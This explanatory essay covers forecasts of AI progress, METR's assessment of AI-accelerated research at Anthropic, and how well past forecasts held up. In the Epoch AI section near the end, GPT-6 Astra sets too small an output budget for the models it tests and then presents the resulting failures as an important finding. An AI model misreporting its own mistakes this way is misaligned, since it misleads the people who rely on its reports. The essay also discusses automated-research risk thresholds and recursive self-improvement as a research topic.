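More than one of these explanations may be true. Delayed work and larger runs have the most support so far, because they explain both the flat years and why the trend bends less for Anthropic, which had no such pause. OpenAI could test them by publishing the training compute of the same 13 models.

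### Why did capability indices not bend at the same time?

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026, although a sharp drop in loss should also raise scores sharply if lower loss makes models more capable. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text, which loss measures, and in how well they use a long output to work through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in the second skill can raise a score while loss hardly changes.

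In a hypothetical example, an index rises by 16 points in 2025, with 14 points from better use of long outputs and 2 from better pretraining. In 2026 it rises by 16 points again, but with 4 from long outputs and 12 from pretraining. The index's chart shows a straight line, even though loss has started to fall much faster.

OpenAI's scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose somewhat more slowly when loss was falling faster. They rose by about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, when loss hardly changed, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when loss fell sharply, they rose by about 18 points a year.

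The note is a preliminary research update, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, and it does not necessarily represent METR's view as an organization. It is still useful to forecasters because it implies that an index can rise steadily while its sources change greatly, just as training compute can rise steadily while progress in chips slows. If developers kept improving both pretraining and the use of long outputs at their best recent rates, the index would rise faster even if no one invented a new method.

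### One speedup for each company

An industry-wide trend usually follows whichever model is best at the time, so its slope can change when a different company takes the lead. Suppose one company's models score 20 and gain 8 points a year, while a rival's score 10 and gain 13. The rival takes the lead after two years. The best score in the industry then rises by 13 points a year instead of 8, although neither company has sped up.

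The 2024 break was a real speedup, but mostly at OpenAI. In a comment written after METR's report on Anthropic, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist (2024) split the ECI scores by developer. The comment appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models, which let it take the lead. Anthropic's slope showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, and after its own break it was again the faster of the two and caught up.

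The two breaks therefore look more like one twofold speedup that reached different companies about a year apart than a fourfold speedup across the industry. If so, nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic's break may also have been due to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived there later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because they were not yet good enough.

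OpenAI's scores did not speed up a second time, even though its engineers have capable coding agents too. This is a serious problem for the view that AI assistance caused the later break. But the data for each company are sparse and noisy, and two companies can double their speed for different reasons. Better information about the cause would have to come from inside the companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

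METR obtained such information in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

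METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

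With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for the difference: the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The separate breaks that nostalgebraist describes would be a third possible reason, because OpenAI had already sped up during METR's comparison period and an industry-wide estimate would therefore start from a faster rate.

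METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the speedup of late 2025. Anthropic's own figures support that caution. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AI can help researchers without leading their projects, but these figures make it a better explanation for the later months than for the start of the break.

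Outsiders cannot check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other AI developers progress faster. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even full access did not settle the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

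Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), grants that someone who saw only the released models could argue that AI capabilities jumped once, with Anthropic's largest family of models, Claude Mythos, without a change in the rate of progress. Unreleased models' scores make that account much harder to defend.

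A jump combined with a smaller change in slope would still fit the scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the later scores quite well. Fitting one line across the jump would exaggerate the rate, as it did in the case at the start of this section. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

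Some of the other possible causes would not last. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor, but Anthropic can't keep multiplying its number of experts. Reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it used a small share of training compute, but dprkay thinks its share is now so high that it may be impossible to double again. If either of these caused most of the speedup, progress should slow back down.

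METR found that in October 2026 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

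### What AI-assisted research would do to a forecast

Farmer and Lafond's random walk takes the average yearly change, $\mu$, as fixed. If AI does part of the research, $\mu$ instead depends on how capable AI has already become:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu(y_t) + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the capability of the best models, and $n_t$ is again the random shock. Past data give the average of $\mu$ at lower levels of capability, when AI helped less. Adding earlier years of data would normally improve the estimate, but in those years people did almost all the work.

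The feedback need not run away, because the research may also get harder. Suppose that every 15 points on a capability index double the useful research a company can do in a month. The table shows how long each further gain takes if the first takes a year:

| Each 15 points are harder than the last by a factor of | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
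| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the top row, each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, so any number of steps would fit into four years. Real progress could not continue this way indefinitely, because the models would still need chips and power. In the middle row, AI's contribution doubles repeatedly, yet the trend stays perfectly straight. Chip design is a precedent for this. Manufacturers have long used computers built from their existing chips to help design the next ones, yet transistor counts kept doubling at about the same pace because the problems grew harder roughly as fast as the research effort grew.

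The rows would be hard to tell apart early on. After two steps, the top and middle rows differ by three months, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimates. Both companies' records, as nostalgebraist describes them, bend sharply and then follow a straight line. That looks more like a new method arriving than like feedback, which should make the slope rise gradually, as dprkay thinks it did during 2026.

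Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into stages. More capable models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The second stage could fail because researchers also need compute for experiments. The strong version of this objection implies that extra labor should have made little difference, since compute growth had not sped up. Davidson thinks Anthropic's twofold speedup rules out the strong version but not a compute shortage later. Progress would also slow if many useful algorithms help only in ever larger training runs. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment.

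Davidson's inference depends on AI having caused the speedup. If reinforcement learning caused it instead, the speedup would mean that research effort had become more productive, which would strengthen the third stage but leave the second untested. Davidson considers the evidence a moderate reason to expect runaway acceleration, but says that it "still could go either way".

The trend's slope could change again even without runaway acceleration. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast if AI takes over AI research completely, even if the feedback is too weak to keep accelerating it. Past trends include no such transition, so a margin of error calculated from them would not account for it.

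## How well have forecasts of AI progress done?

In recent years, AI forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, but their errors have had different sources. Some misjudged how quickly inputs such as computing power and algorithms would improve. Others misjudged how capable a system those inputs would produce. Even a forecaster who is right about both can get the date of a milestone wrong, because nobody knows exactly how much ability the milestone requires.

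### Forecasts built from computing power

Early forecasters often asked when computers would match the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that this would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 2020, a $700 graphics card for video games could already perform about 30 trillion operations a second, but it did not give a computer human intelligence. Moravec underestimated hardware progress, if anything, but the expected ability did not follow from the speed. A fast enough computer still needs a program, and training one takes far more computation than running it.

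Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, had encountered the view that the field's history of hype is a reason to discount new forecasts. Moravec's case supports a narrower conclusion, because his estimate of hardware progress was sound.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used biology to guess how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. The biological comparisons ranged from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about $10^{24}$ operations, to all the computation animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about $10^{41}$. Cotra gave each comparison a weight and calculated a 10% chance that someone could afford the training by 2031, a 50% chance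 by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

A simplified version shows how sensitive the date is. If developers need $G$ times as much effective compute as they have today, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10} G}{h + s + a}$$

where $h$, $s$ and $a$ are the yearly growth in chip price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency, each in powers of ten. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double about every two and a half years, spending every two, and algorithmic efficiency every two to three. That makes $h$ and $a$ about 0.12 and $s$ about 0.15. If $G$ is a trillion, the wait is 31 years. If algorithms instead improve 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues later estimated, $a$ is 0.45 and the wait falls to 17 years. In a discussion of the report on Astral Codex Ten, one objection was that a single wrong parameter can ruin the whole project.

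Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different criticism in 2021, calling biological comparisons a "trick that never works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount a machine needs. Nobody can check this link between computation and ability until someone builds the system. Cotra's forecast of inputs was clearly wrong, because algorithmic efficiency and training budgets both grew faster than Cotra assumed. It is too early to judge the forecast date, though Cotra moved the median earlier, to 2040, in 2022.

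### Experts and superforecasters

Experts have done reasonably well on specific milestones. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers about six years later and judged them, on the whole, "just right". The researchers' long-range forecasts were much less reliable. Two questions describing nearly the same thing produced median dates 77 years apart, 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people and 2138 for the full automation of labor.

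Forecasters did badly in a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized in 2021 to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks in June 2022. At the time of the contest, the best model scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The central forecast for June 2022 was 13%, and the actual score was 50%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57% when the result was about 67%, but overestimated progress in making image recognition robust to deliberate tampering.

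The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model. Google trained an existing language model further on mathematical text and let it write out its steps. Having the model try each problem many times and choose its most common answer then raised the score from 34% to 50%. Little of this depended on faster growth in computing power, so trends in computing power failed to predict the gain in ability. Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, not only Steinhardt's forecasters.

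A larger tournament followed in 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to this question.

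One-year forecasts made around the start of 2025 were much better. Epoch AI compared the median answers to a survey with the best scores at the end of that year, and AI 2027's authors report the result for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
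| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |

Forecasts were too low on two of these, too high on one and almost exactly right on the other. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so forecasters had some warning that AI was improving quickly at mathematics.

Individual forecasters tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, they could give a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

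### Forecasts read off a trend

In January 2026 Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. But it looks fairly good compared with the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks changed.

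The broadest recent review is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, looked back at 18 months of forecasts. He started with the figures he had given in March 2025 for a "continuation of trend", which he had not meant as formal forecasts. He then added the formal ones he made that August for LEAP, a panel that regularly questions experts, superforecasters and the public. He compared these with other people's forecasts and with results so far, and checked whether the results fell inside his own ranges. Some of the comparisons were:

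| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
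| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that someone would have done well by taking what the leaders expected within six months and allowing six to 18 months for it. The answer of 2054 came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, because he expected new discoveries to be much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers.

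Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but his forecast was still less than halfway to the actual score. He did not expect 97% until 2030. He blames two mistakes, one of which was often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. For example, over 16 months, a time horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about 5-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 22-fold. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 10-fold, which is too low by a factor of about two if the faster trend holds.

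Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will therefore underestimate how fast scores rise in the middle of the range. Todd's errors were mainly in his estimate of the trend, but also in how he converted steady progress into a score.

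Some of Todd's forecasts were too slow, but his forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

A review like Todd's is more likely to find forecasts that were too slow than ones that were too fast. If researchers expected an event in 2054 and it happens in 2026, their forecast can be marked wrong immediately, but a mistaken forecast that AI will run whole companies in 2030 can't be marked wrong until then. Todd also chose well-known forecasts rather than a random sample. Questions with a fixed date, such as those about scores at the end of 2026, avoid the first problem, and most of those forecasts were also too slow.

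### How has AI 2027 fared?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might automate its own development. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They called 2027 their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical forecasts held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Forecasters who extrapolated straight-line trends on logarithmic charts did well on capabilities, but events such as elections have no comparable trend to extrapolate.

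In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted, and found an overall pace of about 0.65. A different averaging method gave 0.75. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 0.75.

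AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. If progress runs at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they pushed these dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

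Their later updates show how much a forecast depends on how a measurement is linked to a milestone. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he had lowered the time horizon he thought automation would require, at 80% success, from three years to one. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be.

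Three months later they concluded that progress was ahead of the scenario on one measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that AI 2027 had placed five months later. Under even the most aggressive version of their own model, from August, this had a less than 4% chance. They now think AIs that are better researchers than any human team will probably arrive in 2027. This forecast depends heavily on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's speedup was due to AI.

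### Are the same forecasts too high for real work?

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the opposite criticism to Todd's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of research task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. For the real work, he used OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents affect the company's research, and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the benchmarks, he converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. He made both comparisons at an 80% success rate.

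For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's forecast was too high by factors of 111 and 114. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

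Naam answers three objections, including that the capabilities index may be the wrong starting point, since converting it into hours adds another uncertain step, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so he used little of its data.

The remaining objection, that some real tasks are impossible, can explain a large part of the gap. Researchers may give an agent a task that is badly described or needs a file it cannot open. If a share $u$ of tasks is impossible at every length, an agent succeeds on 80% of all tasks only if its success rate on the others is

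$$P = \frac{0.8}{1-u}$$

If 15% of the tasks are impossible ($u = 0.15$), a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, so tasks had to be 5.5 times shorter to raise the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. On METR's kind of curve, raising the odds to 16:1, which is 94%, requires tasks to be another 5.5 times shorter. The 80% horizon would therefore look 5.5 times too short. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

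A comparison at 50% success is much less sensitive to this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, working without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon at perhaps two or three hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. The gap is then roughly tenfold, which is less than Naam's factor of 33 but still large. This estimate is rough because the 27 hours may come from another company's model.

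Results also differed widely between jobs, which the average does not show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. Fortune (2026) reported that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases where agents worked for four to eight hours and succeeded.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt, with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models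 it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the November round, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own capability index, met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on the index, so it could not have predicted which would do better at this work.

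### How can forecasts be too low and too high at once?

Todd looks at whether people predicted benchmark scores correctly, and finds that their forecasts were mostly too low. Naam looks at whether extrapolated scores reflect what AI does at work, and finds that they overstate it. A forecaster who expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, and also expected any model scoring 94% to replace a researcher, would have underestimated the score and overestimated its practical effect.

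Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that suit reinforcement learning, while work often calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A job can also fail because of a single flaw. Suppose a report has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

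| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 82% is a large gain on a benchmark, but someone still has to correct nearly every report. Another 13 points would make most reports usable without correction. Automation could therefore lag behind scores for years and then catch up quickly. Epoch AI has seen this happen once. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

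However, customers don't need full automation. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, which is a measure of practical value, presumably because a draft that needs an hour of correction can still save a day of work. Forecasts based on benchmarks are too high for work that AI does alone, but they may not be too high for work it does with people.

### Judging a method by one period

In August 2025, many readers thought GPT-5 had refuted AI 2027. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while a curve on the AI 2027 chart reached 4 hours by the end of the year. The commenter could not see how any model would have eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. None did, but the best horizon reached three hours, about seven times GPT-5's, in April 2026. The chart also contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that the horizon had grown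 at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve their model should have produced.

Cautious forecasters looked better than bullish ones in August 2025, but by October 2026 this had reversed. When progress speeds up, every method that assumed a steeper trend improves its record, whether or not it had a good reason to assume one. Todd's many examples are also closer to one observation than to a dozen independent tests, because the same acceleration made most of the forecasts too low. If progress had slowed in 2025 instead, the forecasters who stayed halfway between the old trend and the new one would have looked wise without reasoning any differently.
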